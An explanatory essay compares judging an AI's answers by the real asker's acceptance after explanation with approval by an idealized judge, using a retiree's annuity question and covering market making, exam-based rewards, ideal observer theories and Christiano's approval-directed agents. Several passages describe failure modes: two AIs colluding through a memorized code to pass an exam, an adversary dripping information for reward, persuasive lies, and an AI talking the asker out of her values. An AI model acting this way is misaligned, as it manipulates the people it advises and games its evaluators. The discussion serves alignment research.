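# Judging an AI's answers: acceptance by the real asker after explanation, or approval by an idealized judge

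## Two ways to judge an AI's answers

Writers on AI safety call a question-answering AI an oracle, a name that the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an Oracle AI as one that does nothing in the world except answer questions. They were considering machines more intelligent than people, and the restriction is a safety measure because a system that can only answer has fewer ways to do harm than one that can act. They found that even this narrow design has considerable difficulties.

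Today's chatbots don't exactly fit the definition of an oracle. A language model with internet access can also send emails, query databases and run code, as Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist AI*. In their own project at the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, they are trying to build something closer to an oracle. One component would estimate probabilities, and another would propose hypotheses and arguments for the estimator to check. The public interface would take only questions of fact, which excludes much of what people ask.

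A real person, the asker, puts a question to an AI and receives an answer, usually with an explanation. An explanation here is anything the asker sees or hears in support of the answer, whether or not it reflects how the AI reached it. Whoever trains or tests the AI needs a standard for what counts as a good answer. One standard is whether the asker accepts the answer after the explanation. Another is whether an imagined judge, with full information and no errors of reasoning, would approve of it. An AI can meet one standard and fail the other.

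### Why "give the correct answer" is not yet an objective

Correctness is a good objective for questions whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code that can be run against tests. Developers train models on these questions by rewarding them whenever the check succeeds. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring guides for language models, states that this method fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks because no program can verify the result. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists commonsense reasoning and ethical deliberation among the tasks that have no answer key. Any reward on such tasks only stands in for the quality the developer cares about, and a model can learn to earn the reward without improving on that quality. Developers still train on these tasks, using written criteria or human ratings,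 but someone must first decide what the criteria should favor.

An answer can pass a check and still be useless. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks what her next meeting is, and the system correctly replies that it is the one after her current meeting. Judging usefulness requires an end user, though the same paper cautions that this may not work well in practice.

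Another difficulty is that many questions mix facts with the asker's own values. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which calls for experiments on how people judge AI systems, considers a model that learns from people's verdicts on which statements are "better". People would favor "rain falls from clouds", which is a plain fact, and also "rain is good for plants", which includes an evaluation. They don't report how much of each verdict came from facts and how much from values, and the model has no clean way to separate the two.

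Questions of this mixed kind are common. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort real prompts by what the user wanted from the AI. In a dataset of 8,526 prompts collected in 2026, 38% were subjective personal questions, such as whether to leave a job or whether a manager's criticism was fair. Many such questions have no agreed true answer because the answer depends on incomplete information and the user's own values. Users often still wanted a verdict. Over 90% of the prompts about people's motives or about right and wrong called for the AI's own interpretation or judgment instead of a range of considerations, as did about 45% of the prompts asking what to do.

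Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found a much lower figure using a narrower definition. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted only conversations in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. These made up roughly 6% of about 639,000 conversations, and 11% of the guidance conversations concerned personal finance. Cheng and colleagues also counted requests to interpret someone's behavior or to write a personal message, which probably explains some of the gap. Anthropic lists what good guidance means, and how to measure it, among its open questions.

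Such questions may still have a right answer, though it sometimes depends on the customs of a particular community. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* says a person may fail to give the right answer because of biases, missing expertise, or a problem too large to think through in the time available. The paper suggests defining the right answer as the one the person would give without these limitations. A developer without an answer key can therefore use what the asker does say, or what she would say under much better conditions.

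### The annuity question

A retired 66-year-old teacher has grown children and $200,000 in savings. She asks an AI whether to put the savings into an annuity, a contract in which she pays an insurer a lump sum and receives an income for life. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around half of adults in the United States and Britain report using language models for financial guidance.

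Part of her question is factual. An American broker's page, *Annuity Payout Rates*, gives an average payout in June 2026 of $616 a month per $100,000 for a woman of 66, or $1,232 a month for the teacher's $200,000. At that rate, the payments add up to $200,000 after about thirteen and a half years, when she is 79. According to the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, a woman of 66 lives another 19.87 years on average. About 75% of women alive at 66 reach 80, and about 35% reach 90. The table uses 2023 death rates for the whole population, so it is only a starting point for estimating how long she will live.

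Inflation and fees belong to the factual part too. If the payment never rises and prices go up by, say, 3% a year, then after twenty years her $1,232 will buy what about $680 buys now. Brown, Kling and colleagues (2008) note in *Why Don't People Insure Late Life Consumption?* that annuities typically pay out less than a fair bet would. Insurers have administrative costs, and people who buy annuities tend to expect long lives. The choice of insurer matters as well, because the best quote on the broker's page would pay the teacher $70 a month more than the average one. She should get this right the first time, because most annuity contracts are nearly irreversible.

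The other part of her question concerns what she values. An annuity protects her against outliving her money, but in its plain form the payments stop at her death and her children receive nothing from it. She can buy a version with a cash refund, in which the insurer pays her heirs whatever part of the purchase price it has not yet paid to her. On the broker's averages, that version would pay her $1,186 a month, $46 less than the plain one. She can look up that difference, but whether protecting her children's inheritance is worth $46 a month depends on how much she fears running short at 90 and how much she wants to leave behind.

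She could also buy an annuity with only part of her money. *Why annuity odds are now favouring retirees*, a guide from the British consumer group Which?, describes combining an annuity that covers the essentials with investments that the retiree can draw on when needed. The AI could answer "yes, all of it", "no", or "half of it", and each answer strikes a different balance between security and inheritance.

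### The notation

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is the answer and $e$ is the explanation. The question should include the asker's circumstances and priorities as well as the words she types, because the words alone are a poor guide. Choukhmane and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 prompts written by ordinary Americans, and it recommended a larger share of diversified stock funds to men than to women. About two thirds of the difference came from what men and women wrote. The remaining third appeared when the researchers attached different gender labels to the same prompts. A teacher's situation is the same whether or not she remembers to mention her children in the prompt.

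Actual endorsement is the verdict of the real asker, $H$:

$$H(q, a, e) \in \{0, 1\}$$

The value is 1 if she accepts the answer after hearing the explanation, and 0 otherwise. The notation does not specify how to obtain a considered verdict from her. Current training already relies on a related but cruder standard. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes today's most powerful systems as learning first from human text and then from rewards for answers that users approve. Approving a reply requires much less of a user than weighing an answer together with the case for it.

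Idealized endorsement is the verdict of an imagined judge, $H^*$:

$$H^*(q, a) \in \{0, 1\}$$

The idealized judge has full information and makes no reasoning errors. The judge is often an improved version of the asker, so the teacher's idealized judge would still care about the teacher's children. Philosophers differ over how much to improve the asker. Nobody can observe the judge's verdict, because the judge does not exist.

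Only the first verdict depends on $e$. The idealized judge knows all the relevant facts and has drawn the right conclusions from them, so an explanation would not change the verdict. The teacher has limited time and only a few facts, and most of what she knows about annuities may come from the AI.

An annuity survey by Brown and colleagues shows how much this can matter. In December 2007 they asked 1,342 people over 50 which of two fictitious people had made the better choice. In one comparison, the first person had an income of $650 a month until death, and the second had a savings account worth the same on average, given the odds of dying at each age. Some respondents read how much each person could spend and for how long. Others read a description in terms of investment, which gave the $100,000 at the start and the earnings, and said that the life income would be worth nothing at the end.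 When any money left after death went to charity, 72% of those who read the spending description preferred the life income, compared with 21% of those who read the investment description.

The products and the odds were the same in both versions. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 51 people in every 100 would endorse the life income after one description and reject it after the other. For those people, the same answer to the same question gives $H(q, a, e_1) = 1$ and $H(q, a, e_2) = 0$, but $H^*(q, a)$ can have only one of those values. The respondents were judging imaginary people's choices and had none of their own money at stake, so the effect on a real purchase could well be smaller. Brown and colleagues call the test preliminary.

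They also varied who would receive any money left over. When it went to the respondents' idea of the person's children instead of to charity, support for the life income under the spending description fell from 72% to 59%. This changes $q$, not $e$. Because something different is at stake, an idealized judge might reasonably change its verdict too.

### Four cases

Suppose the AI tells the teacher "yes, all of it", meaning a plain annuity with no refund. Her verdict and the idealized judge's verdict can combine in four ways.

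| Who endorses the answer | $H(q, a, e)$ | $H^*(q, a)$ | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | The teacher cares most about never running short. She hears a fair account of the payouts and accepts, and full information would support her. |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | She cares most about leaving money to her children. She learns that the payments stop at her death and declines, and full information would support that too. |
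| Only the asker | 1 | 0 | She cares most about leaving money to her children, but the explanation dwells on the monthly income and never mentions what happens at her death. She accepts. |
| Only the idealized judge | 0 | 1 | She cares most about never running short, but the explanation presents the annuity as an investment that ends up worth nothing. She declines. |

A different explanation could change the teacher's verdict in any of these cases, but not the idealized judge's. If the AI had mentioned in the third case that the payments stop at her death, she would probably have declined, and the two verdicts would have matched.

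Disagreement between the asker and the idealized judge matters because an AI rewarded for satisfying one of them gets full credit for advice the other rejects. If the AI is rewarded for the asker's acceptance, it gets that credit even when she would have refused the advice with better information and can't undo the purchase. Rewarding it for the judge's approval instead gives it full credit for advice that she, the owner of the savings, has heard and turned down.

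## Acceptance by the asker once the answer is explained

Whether the asker accepts an answer depends on both the answer and how the conversation goes. A developer who wants to count acceptances must first decide who gives the explanation, how long it may take, whether the asker can ask questions, whether she hears opposing arguments, what counts as accepting, and when to record the verdict. If $C$ is a full set of these conditions, actual endorsement is $H_C(q, a, e)$, the asker's verdict under $C$ on answer $a$ to question $q$ after explanation $e$.

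Suppose the AI again tells the teacher to put all her savings into a plain annuity. She worries about running short of money but also wants to leave something to her children. Each row below changes only one of the six conditions.

| Condition | She might accept if | She might decline if |
|---|---|---|
| Who explains | the AI that gave the answer makes the case for it | an adviser with no stake in the answer explains it |
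| How long it takes | the explanation stops after the monthly income | there is time to cover what inflation does to that income over twenty years |
| Questions | she can only read | she can ask what her children would receive |
| Opposing arguments | she hears only the case for the plain annuity | she also hears that a cash refund would cost her $46 a month |
| What counts as accepting | "that sounds sensible" is enough | only a signed application counts |
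| When the developer records it | she answers straight away | she answers a week later, after talking to her children |

In the row on questions, the AI writes that the annuity will pay the asker $1,232 a month for as long as she lives. If she can only read, nothing prompts her to think about her death, and she says yes. If she can type a reply, she asks about her children, learns that they would get nothing, and says no. The AI gives the same answer and opens with the same explanation in both cases.

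A developer who chooses the conditions for an explanation by which ones lead to the best verdicts needs a standard for comparing verdicts. If that standard is how close the asker comes to what she would think with full information, the developer is using the idealized judge. The alternative is to use conditions that the asker herself considers fair. A reasonable default would let her ask questions and hear at least one objection, and would record her acceptance only when she has no more questions and can refuse without penalty.

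### Ratings, satisfaction, obedience and understanding

A rating given when the reply appears, such as a thumbs-up, comes before the asker has heard the case for the answer. Satisfaction is a feeling about the conversation, and it can differ from acceptance. The teacher could enjoy the chat and turn down the annuity, or accept it while feeling disappointed that her savings won't stretch as far as she had hoped.

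Obedience is harder to tell apart from acceptance, because the asker says yes in both cases. An obedient asker would have said yes to any explanation, even a very poor one. So would someone who had already made up her mind, so a single verdict can't reveal obedience. A developer could look for it across many askers by giving a randomly chosen group a weaker explanation. If that group accepts the answer as often as the others do, the explanation probably has little effect on their verdicts.

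Whether the asker understands an answer depends on what she can do afterwards. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026), a proposal for using AI in research and teaching, uses the term "capability residual" for what a person can explain or do after the task when asked to demonstrate it. The teacher's acceptance of the answer isn't evidence that she could explain to her daughter how the annuity works.

### Testing understanding with an exam

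A February 2017 forum post, *True understanding comes from passing exams*, proposes rewarding an AI for what a human has learned from it. The author thought that getting a true statement out of an AI isn't that hard in principle, but the statement may be too technical for anyone to follow. It may also mislead, as when an AI reports that a strategy will reduce cancer and leaves out that everyone will be dead.

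In the proposal, the AI talks to a human, who then answers one question drawn at random from a very large set. The AI is rewarded if the human answers correctly. With a small set, the AI could have the human memorize the answers, so the author wanted a set too large for even a machine to memorize. The AI would then do better by teaching something general.

Many of these questions would start out as formal statements about the AI's model of the world, so a second AI puts them into plain words. The second AI must not know the answer, or it could tell the human. It also never sees the human or learns what the first AI said. Both AIs start with the same beliefs, and the designer picks questions for which those beliefs make "yes" and "no" almost exactly equally likely. The first AI then receives extra evidence, which it has to convey to the human. The set includes the negation of every question,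 so a human who always says "no" gets half of them right. An exam after every conversation would be tiresome, so each conversation has only some probability of being followed by a surprise exam.

One question for the teacher could be whether the insurer would have paid out less than she paid in if she died at 75. It would, because nine years of payments come to about $133,000. Another could be whether her payment at 86 would still buy more than half of what it buys now if prices rise by 3% a year. It would buy slightly more than half. She could answer every such question correctly and still keep her money in the bank. The exam also can't include a question about whether protecting her children's inheritance is worth $46 a month, because nobody has an answer key for that.

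A reader of the post thought the two AIs could cheat. The first would compress its advice into a short code and have the human memorize it using a memory palace, a technique for remembering items by picturing them as objects in an imagined building. The second would then translate a technical question into something like "Is the third object in the memory palace a warm color?" The human would pass without understanding anything. The author agreed that this could work but called it brittle, because both AIs would have to know the exact sequence of objects. The author saw the big unknown as whether memorized codes would beat real understanding over a billion or more questions.

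Another reader found it hard to think of suitable questions, because a program must be able to generate them in bulk, people must be unable to follow them at first, and the second AI must be able to make them clear. Exam questions are easier to find for the factual half of the annuity question, because payout and mortality tables yield plenty that the teacher can already follow. So an exam seems a good way to supplement her verdict on the facts, but not to replace her verdict on the rest.

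### Acceptance given and acceptance predicted

Often the asker won't want the full explanation. If the teacher reads "yes, all of it" on her phone and closes the app, she has heard no explanation and $H_C(q, a, e)$ has no value. An AI that aims at her acceptance must then estimate what she would have said:

$$\hat{H}_C(q, a) = P\big(H_C(q, a, e) = 1 \text{ if she heard } e\big)$$

Actual acceptance happens in a conversation, but predicted acceptance is about a conversation that didn't take place. Relying on predictions therefore makes the standard partly counterfactual, as approval by an idealized judge always is. But the teacher exists, so the developer can arrange the missing conversation. As with the surprise exam, the AI could explain its answer to one asker in twenty, picked at random. If it predicted that 90% of them would accept and only 70% do, its predictions are 20 points too high.

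The prediction also depends on which explanation the AI has in mind. If any explanation that gets the asker to accept an answer counts, opposite answers can both pass. Suppose an asker's view of the life income depends on how it is described, as it apparently did for many people in the annuity survey. An AI could correctly predict that she would accept "yes" after one explanation and "no" after another. One solution is to aim for the view she would hold after hearing everything, when no further argument would change her mind.

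### Market making

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a way to train an AI to predict that view. The method uses a human and two models, here called the predictor and the adversary. For a yes-or-no question, it works as follows.

1. The predictor estimates the probability that the human will say yes at the end of the procedure.
2. The adversary writes a text meant to bring the human to a view as far as possible from that estimate.
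3. The predictor takes the new text into account and estimates again.
4. The two models repeat this until the estimates stop changing.
5. The human considers all the texts and gives a final probability.

Training then moves the predictor's estimates toward the human's final figure and rewards the adversary for each change it caused in the estimates. After training, the developer discards the adversary and deploys the predictor.

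Suppose the question is whether the teacher should buy the plain annuity, and the predictor starts with a probability of $p_1 = 0.70$ that she will say yes. The adversary does best by pushing this estimate down, so it writes that the payments stop at her death and her children will receive nothing. The estimate then falls to $p_2 = 0.25$. The adversary's reward for this round is the size of the change, $|0.25 - 0.70| = 0.45$.

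In the next round the adversary has more to gain by pushing up. It writes that about 35% of women her age reach 90, by which time her savings might have run out. The estimate rises to $p_3 = 0.30$, which earns the adversary only 0.05. No later text moves it noticeably, and the loop stops. The teacher reads everything and gives a final probability of $p^* = 0.30$. With a logarithmic score, a common way to grade probability forecasts, the predictor's loss on each estimate is

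$$L_t = -p^* \ln p_t - (1 - p^*) \ln(1 - p_t)$$

The loss is 0.95 for the first estimate, 0.62 for the second and 0.61 for the third, which is the lowest possible here. After many questions like this one, the predictor should learn to start near 0.30. The teacher could then ask it whether she would probably accept the answer, without reading any of the arguments, and get a predicted acceptance. For questions that need more than a yes or no, the predictor gives probabilities for the answers the human might write.

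The name comes from prediction markets, in which people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. A trader who can influence the event can make money by buying shares and then pushing the probability away from the current price. If the price still doesn't move, it probably already reflects everything she could do. In Hubinger's procedure, the predictor sets the price, and the adversary's arguments take the place of the trader's actions.

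The adversary must care only about its reward in the current round. If it planned ahead, it could release what it knows in tiny pieces and earn more overall. A commenter doubted that the loop would settle even with this restriction, giving the example of a large number of coin flips that the human can inspect only one at a time. If the predictor gave the right number of heads from the start, the adversary could never move the estimate and would earn nothing. By revealing one random coin per round, it shifts the estimate by half a head each time and keeps earning. Hubinger replied that such an adversary is considering how its habits shape the predictor, which he would count as planning ahead. He suggested ways to train it not to do this, but said it was still pretty unknown whether they would work.

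A more basic objection, which Hubinger accepted, is that some false arguments might convince a person more than any true one, even after she has heard every counterargument. His main remedy is cross-examination. Each text comes with a copy of the model that wrote it, and the adversary can question or inspect that copy in a later round to show that an earlier text was a lie. If the human then disregards the lie, it has no effect on the final answer, and the adversary should learn that lying doesn't help. Hubinger also thought the result would probably be better than that of debate, where the human hears only two positions, but he wasn't very confident of this.

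Cross-examination might well catch lies, but it would do little about the investment description in the annuity survey, which contained nothing false. Only another text, describing the same income in terms of spending, could counter it. Whether the teacher would then weigh the two fairly or side with the more vivid one depends on her, and repetition can't guarantee fairness. One commenter described a worse case, in which the first text persuades the human to stop reading, so later texts have no effect and the adversary gets the largest reward available.

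Some questions also take too long to settle. Another commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, a question people still argue about today. If the procedure stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns whatever view the person held at that point. Hubinger intended the procedure to stop only when the estimates settle. He couldn't say what a trained predictor would do with a question that takes longer to settle than any in its training, because that depends on facts about neural networks that researchers don't know.

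### Trying it out

Holmes built a toy version as a course project in 2024, described in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*. The project showed that openly available language models could play both roles, but left out the training steps.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran the full loop on 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. They used prompts instead of training, and the same model played both predictor and adversary. The predictor gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The adversary then wrote one sentence to move that probability as far as possible "without making up information". The loop stopped after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another. This is a loose test of agreement, because the sequence 0.45, 0.52, 0.60 would count as settled even though the answer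 changed from no to yes.

The researchers compared the accuracy of each model's first and last judgments on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The Qwen models gained 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the set. The GPT models gained 2.7 points on questions built around popular misconceptions and lost 1 point on questions about justice. One mid-sized Qwen model gained 20 points on the justice questions, but accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Some of the gain may come simply from giving a model more chances to reason.

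In this experiment, the final view came from the model that had been arguing with itself, not from a human, and every question had an answer key. The results are therefore some evidence that repeated challenges can make models more accurate, especially those in the Qwen family, but they don't show whether a predictor can learn what a real asker would finally think. Gho and colleagues also assumed good faith on both sides and left deceptive arguments for later work.

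*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends the idea beyond yes-or-no questions and changes what earns a reward. In its example, a person gives an event a 10% chance. A persuasive claim raises their estimate to 40%, and further context lowers it to 20%. An AI that collects its reward as soon as the person has heard the claim does better by leaving the context out.

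They propose instead to wait until all the information is in and then measure how much each piece improved the decision. By their formula, with a logarithmic score, the claim looks worth 0.31 when the person has heard nothing else. Once she has the context, the claim's value falls to about −0.05, because 40% turns out to be a worse estimate than the 10% she started with. The context is worth about 0.09. This is a strong reason to wait to record the asker's verdict until someone has had the chance to add what the first explanation left out.

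### Hard cases

Suppose the teacher accepts the annuity because the explanation sounded expert, and then can't say what her children would receive. Under the default conditions this is still actual endorsement, since she heard the case, could have asked questions and said yes. A developer could require her to pass a short exam before her yes counts. That would guard against some false acceptances but also overrule people who sensibly leave the details to an adviser they trust. It seems better to record the verdict and the exam result separately. Acceptance on trust has drawbacks, however. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that people who take something on trust can't adapt it or pass it on as they could if they understood it. They also warn that an AI which wins trust with facile explanations today may be asked for fewer explanations later.

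The teacher might instead answer every exam question correctly and agree that the annuity would protect her, but still refuse because she prefers to keep the money for her children. The AI rightly scores 0, because "yes, all of it" included a judgment about her priorities that she doesn't share. But it would also score 0 for telling her the truth if she refused to believe that the payments stop at her death. Acceptance is therefore a better test of the recommendation than of the facts behind it, and a developer who can separate the two should check the facts some other way.

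An explanation can also be too long to follow. Truong and colleagues model explaining as a search. The explainer goes through its own concepts one at a time until it finds one that the listener shares and can build on. If the explainer has $N_R$ concepts, all linked to one another, and the listener shares $N_K$ of them, the expected number of attempts is

$$E(T) = \frac{N_R}{N_K + 1}$$

With 100 concepts, the explainer needs 20 attempts to reach a shared one if the listener shares four of them, and 5 attempts if she shares nineteen. Each failure also gives her reason to think they have less in common than she had hoped, so she may reasonably give up before the explainer reaches a shared concept, even though one exists. This happens in the model even though both sides are honest and the listener is more patient than real askers, since she will follow a chain of reasoning of any length.

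The commenters on market making discussed a similar problem, in which a human who can add only two numbers at a time has to judge the sum of a long list. Hubinger suggested letting the adversary cite the predictor's own totals for the two halves. If these are 40 and 55, the human only has to check that they add up to 95. But she has to trust the predictor's totals for the halves, and a commenter pointed out that such trust can be circular. The predictor might defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing "2 + 5 = 8", and then defend "2 + 5 = 8" by citing "8 − 5 = 2".

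Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh found that their own method can fail for this reason too. In one of their examples, an argument that takes little effort refutes the right answer, and the reply that would rescue it takes far more effort than the right answer justifies, so the AI never offers that answer. If the developer treats an unfinished explanation as a refusal, an AI that seeks acceptance will also favor answers it can explain quickly. For example, "Yes, all of it" takes less explaining than a plan that puts half the savings into an annuity and invests the rest, regardless of which suits the teacher better.

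The hardest case is an explanation that changes what the asker values. Suppose the teacher first wants to leave money to her children. The AI remarks that grown children ought to support themselves, she comes to agree, and she accepts the plain annuity. Her verdict is 1, but her priorities are part of the question $q$ and they have changed, so she has accepted an answer to a different question.

Ruling out every such change would be too strict. If she learns that her children don't need the money, it makes sense for her plans to change. In the first version she learned nothing new about her children, and the AI only talked her out of caring. Real conversations will often mix new facts with this kind of persuasion. A developer can at least ask her to state her priorities before the explanation and again afterwards. If they have changed, she should see both statements side by side and have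 some time away from the AI before her acceptance counts.

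## Approval by an idealized judge

A developer who doubts the teacher's own verdict could ask what a better judge would say. Philosophers have long described such judges, mostly to explain what makes a life good or an act right, but their descriptions differ. Idealized endorsement therefore depends on the version $v$ of the judge, much as actual endorsement depends on the conditions $C$ under which the asker hears the explanation. A developer who uses idealized endorsement has to pick one $H^*_v(q, a)$ out of many.

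### Judges with experience and a judge with no stake

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill proposed a test for which of two pleasures is more valuable. The competent judges are the people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, it is the more valuable, and if they disagree, the majority decides.

Mill's judges are real people. He requires only that they have experienced both ways of living and are in the habit of observing themselves. A developer could look for retirees who have lived on an annuity and have also managed their own savings. But Mill asks the judges only which way of living feels better, apart from morality and consequences, so they would ignore what the teacher's children would inherit. Mill also thought that people who choose lower pleasures have often lost the capacity for higher ones, which disqualifies them as judges. A developer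 who reasoned this way could dismiss every retiree who disliked annuities.

According to Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Mill's test helped inspire theories on which a person's good is what she would want if she were fully informed. For instance, someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, but would benefit from eating it if she would love the taste.

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth described a judge who doesn't start from any particular person's values. On his theory, calling an act right means saying that any "ideal observer" would approve of it. The observer has six traits.

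| Trait | Meaning | In the teacher's case |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient about non-moral facts | knows everything except what is right or wrong | knows how long she will live and whether the insurer will stay solvent |
| Omnipercipient | imagines every situation as vividly as if perceiving it | pictures her at 90 without savings as clearly as her children receiving a check |
| Disinterested | has no stake in particular people or things | gains nothing from her choice and has no favorites among those it affects |
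| Dispassionate | feels no emotions such as jealousy or personal hatred | isn't swayed by affection for her or her children |
| Consistent | reacts the same way to the same case | would give the same verdict on another retiree in exactly her position |
| Otherwise normal | resembles an ordinary human in every other respect | can still care that someone is short of money |

Firth left moral facts out of the ideal observer's knowledge because defining "right" by the observer's approval would be circular if the observer already knew which acts were right.

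Jason Kawall argues in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) that people can use the theory without reasoning like this observer. He says the theory explains what makes acts right and leaves people free to find out which acts are right by ordinary means, such as talking to others who may notice their biases. He compares this to predicting how a bat will react, which people can do without echolocation. A developer would still need something observable to use in place of the ideal observer's verdict.

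Firth's observer fits moral questions better than others. If the teacher asked whether it would be wrong to leave everything to one child, an impartial judge would be a natural choice. Whether to buy an annuity is mostly not a moral question, and an observer with no stake in her retirement might approve of either decision.

### A judge who gives advice

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) idealizes an actual person, $A$. Her idealized self, $A^+$, has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full information about $A$'s body, mind, circumstances and history and the laws that govern them. $A^+$ also makes no mistakes in choosing means to her ends. What matters is what $A^+$ would want $A$ to want if $A^+$ were in $A$'s position.

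Railton's example is a traveler named Lonnie, who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

Railton asks what $A^+$ wants for $A$ because the improvement changes what $A^+$ wants for itself. $A^+$ presumably doesn't want more information, since it already has all there is, but it could still want $A$ to seek some. If an AI's answers were judged by whether the idealized judge wants them for its own use, every informative answer would fail, because the judge already knows the information.

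More knowledge can also change a person's tastes. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes a laborer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving difficult theorems. That self's desire for a hard problem is little evidence of what would make a good life for the laborer. Shemmer calls Railton's solution to this problem the advice model.

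An annuity shows the difference clearly, because a judge that could predict when the teacher would die would not need insurance against outliving her savings. If she were going to die at 95, the judge would know that the contract would pay about $429,000 for $200,000, and could still advise her to buy it.

The advice model doesn't specify what standards the adviser should use. Shemmer points out that John may want his neighbor to clean their shared path more often for John's own benefit. Similarly, the fully informed self might want things for the actual self that serve the informed self's own goals. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would make the account circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the account is supposed to define what is good for the actual self.

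Shemmer instead requires the advice to be reasonable and, at least in principle, something the actual self could reasonably accept. The actual self may not be able to follow the justification, but someone she has good reason to trust must be able to. If her fully informed self goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, it can't simply tell her to convert too. This requirement brings explanation back into the idealized standard, although nobody has to give the explanation. Shemmer concludes that even the best reading of Railton's account clashes with ordinary intuitions about well-being.

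Railton himself had doubts about whether $A^+$ is definite enough. He accepted that a person has more than one best option if several sets of wants appeal to $A^+$ equally. He found it harder to say whether there is a fact about what $A^+$ would want at all. People can usually say how one new fact would change someone's desires, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him. A long series of such changes might lead to $A^+$, provided their order doesn't affect the result, which Railton admitted was a big "if".

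### Approval as a target for an AI

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an idealized judge for AI systems in 2014. His approval-directed agent estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action "if he considered it at length" and takes the action with the highest expected rating. For a question-answering AI, the actions are the answers it could give. If $R(q, a)$ is the rating, from 0 to 1, that the asker would give after long consideration, the AI chooses

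$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[R(q, a)]$$

This AI aims at what the person would approve of, which can differ from what works. In chess, it would choose the moves the person thinks are good. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected the AI's mistakes to do less harm than those of an AI that pursues outcomes of its own. For example, if the rater is bored and careless, the AI would probably do sloppy work but wouldn't resist changes to its bad instructions.

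The ratings have to reflect how good each option is, as well as which is best. Christiano imagined an AI deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. The AI also thinks the rater knows whether the bridge will hold. If the rater gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving has an expected rating of 0.99, so the AI drives across.

The same thing can happen to the teacher. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that, after long thought, she would find the plain annuity best, and a 40% chance that she would prefer to keep all her savings. Putting half into an annuity would be her second choice either way. If only the best option scores, the annuity has an expected rating of 0.6 and the half-and-half plan gets 0, so the AI recommends the annuity. Now suppose she instead gives the annuity 1 if it is best and 0.1 if it isn't, and gives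 half and half 0.8 in both cases. The annuity's expected rating is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.64$, which is less than 0.8, so the AI recommends half and half. A yes or no from the judge leaves out how good she finds each option, which matters whenever the AI is unsure what the judge would say.

Christiano's judge is much less idealized than Railton's. Christiano suggested a judge who thinks for a few hours at a desk under completely normal conditions. He later argued that a judge who rates an action needs to know what the AI knows and nothing more. For example, if one of two boxes contains a diamond, the judge only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given the AI's evidence.

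This makes the judge similar to the asker whose acceptance an AI might predict. Both are the real person after some further thought, and a developer could give the person those few hours and record the result. Unlike a fully informed judge, this one could be swayed by how the AI describes the options, as the people in the annuity survey apparently were. How much the two standards differ therefore depends on how much the developer improves the judge.

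### A person consulting copies of herself

Christiano also tried to define a stronger kind of reflection, which he called considered judgment. A person's considered judgment about a question is what she would say after spending a few days on it with the usual tools, such as reasoning, programming, experiments and conversation. She would also have a machine that instantly gives her considered judgment about any other question. The definition refers to itself, since the machine's answers are what she would have said after the same process.

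In 2016 he described the idea more simply as HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person has a question-answering machine, which answers each question exactly as she would if she had the machine. Let $T(q; M)$ be the teacher's answer to $q$ after a fixed amount of time with machine $M$. A version with two levels of consultation is

$$J_0(q) = T(q; \text{no machine}), \quad J_1(q) = T(q; J_0), \quad J_2(q) = T(q; J_1)$$

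Suppose the teacher wants some security but would also like to leave something to her children. At level 2 she asks the machine two questions, and the copy that answers each one asks two simpler questions. The copies can consult the payout and mortality tables.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | How long would $200,000 last at $1,232 a month? | About thirteen and a half years, if it earns nothing |
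| 0 | How many women of 66 reach 80? | About 75% |
| 1 | If I keep my savings and spend $1,232 a month, how likely am I to outlive them? | About 75%, if they earn nothing |
| 0 | What would the plain annuity leave my children if I died at 75? | Nothing |
| 0 | What would the version with a cash refund leave them? | About $72,000 |
| 1 | What would the plain annuity cost my children if I died at 75, and what would I gain? | They would lose about $72,000, and I would have received about $5,000 more |
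| 2 | Should I put all my savings into the plain annuity? | No, I should buy the version with the refund |

The copies do the arithmetic, and the teacher at the top weighs security against inheritance, though she could also have asked a copy to spend its time on the weighing. With no machine and little time, she might have looked only at the monthly income and said yes, so $J_0$ and $J_2$ can give different verdicts on the same answer.

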